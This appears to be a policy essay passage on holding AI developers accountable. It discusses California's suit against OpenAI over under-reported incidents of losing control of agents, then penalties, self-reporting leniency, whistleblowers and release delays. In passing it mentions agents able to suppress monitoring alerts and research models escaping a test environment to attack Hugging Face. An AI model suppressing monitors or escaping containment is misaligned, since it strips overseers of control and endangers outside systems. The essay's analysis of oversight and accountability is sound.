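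OpenAI told California investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, and the company may have had good reasons to leave out trivial cases. Still, this is early evidence that a public authority can learn things that a company's own reports omit.

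The attorney general's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, a regulator with legal power to demand records may still need a judge to force a developer to produce them, and could wait months.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The reply about other labs doesn't answer the claim about misleading statements, because OpenAI could still have described a shared problem inaccurately. The reports and safeguards may matter more when the court decides what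 OpenAI should have to change.

California wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every customer who received a misleading assurance. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders are likely to matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

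### Do penalties make companies hide problems?

A company that expects punishment for each failure it admits has a reason to admit fewer, and the cases against AI developers use the companies' own disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's publications against it, including an October report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and a later research paper on how hard capable models are to supervise. The four advocacy groups quote Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. A cautious lawyer at a rival company might now recommend publishing less.

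Twitter announced its own failure and still paid $150 million, which could also support the advice to keep failures quiet. But Facebook kept quiet about Cambridge Analytica and paid more than 30 times as much. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show which choice was better.

US environmental law provides better evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives much or all of the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own checks, report it within 21 days and fix it promptly. It can still recover the money they saved by breaking the rule. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, and if they received immunity for what they reported. In a later study, they found that companies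 that reported violations went on to improve their compliance. So the threat of punishment and leniency for honesty seem to work together, at least where inspectors visit often enough for companies to fear discovery.

#### Credit for coming forward

Leniency alone may not be enough to get AI developers to confess, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer skipped a biology test and would pay $1 million whether it confessed or someone else found out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, silence has an expected cost of $100,000, so confessing would be more expensive even if the penalty for a prompt confession were cut to $250,000. For confession to be cheaper, the penalty for concealment would also have to rise above $2.5 million, or the chance of discovery above 25%. Damage to its reputation might make the developer even less willing to confess.

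SB 53 has no fixed discount on penalties for companies that report their own failures, although the attorney general can decide whether to sue and how much to ask for. A written rule like the EPA's would be more useful, because managers need to know the terms before they decide whether to report a failure. The discount should exclude failures that an auditor was about to find. It should also exclude repeated failures, because otherwise a developer could skip a test before every launch and get the discount each time by reporting it.

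Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own errors confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally doesn't penalise an accidental violation that the pilot reports within ten days. A similar system would suit the smaller lapses in an AI safety program, such as an engineer accidentally turning off a monitor. It would work less well for deliberate violations, such as a decision by senior managers to launch without a test.

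#### Whistleblowers

Protecting whistleblowers makes every penalty more effective because it raises the chance of discovery. In the example, if a biology tester's willingness to speak up raised that chance to 50%, the developer would face an expected penalty of $500,000 for staying silent, and confessing for a reduced penalty would be cheaper. The developer's own staff can raise the chance of discovery more than journalists or outside researchers can, because only staff are likely to know about a skipped test.

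Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection under SB 53. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack did so internally, and the public didn't learn of the warning until much later. A regulator could offer staff a confidential contact and promise to investigate every credible report. Gray similarly suggests that privacy assessors could be required to examine complaints from consumer groups as well as the company's list of controls.

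#### Delaying releases

Instead of imposing a fine, a regulator could also block a launch until the company had a valid test report, as in the FTC's proposal for Meta. A month's delay to a leading model would hurt a company with billions of dollars in revenue far more than a $1 million fine. Managers would have a reason to cooperate quickly, because the delay would end when the company fixed the problem. The regulator also wouldn't have to prove that anyone had acted unreasonably.

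The higher stakes would put more pressure on whoever signs the report. A tester whose bad result could delay a launch for a month might face demands to rerun the test until the score improved. A release rule would therefore need the safeguards that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, especially random assignment and rechecks. It would also need an exception for urgent security fixes, because delaying a repair to a model already in use could increase the risk.

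A rule about public releases also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from research models during a test. But the same principle could apply before release. A rule could require a developer to prove that a test environment is cut off from the internet before running cyberattack tests there, and to stop all such tests after an escape until an outsider has confirmed the repair. Such a rule would have barred OpenAI's on-call staff from letting the test continue after the alert on 27 June.
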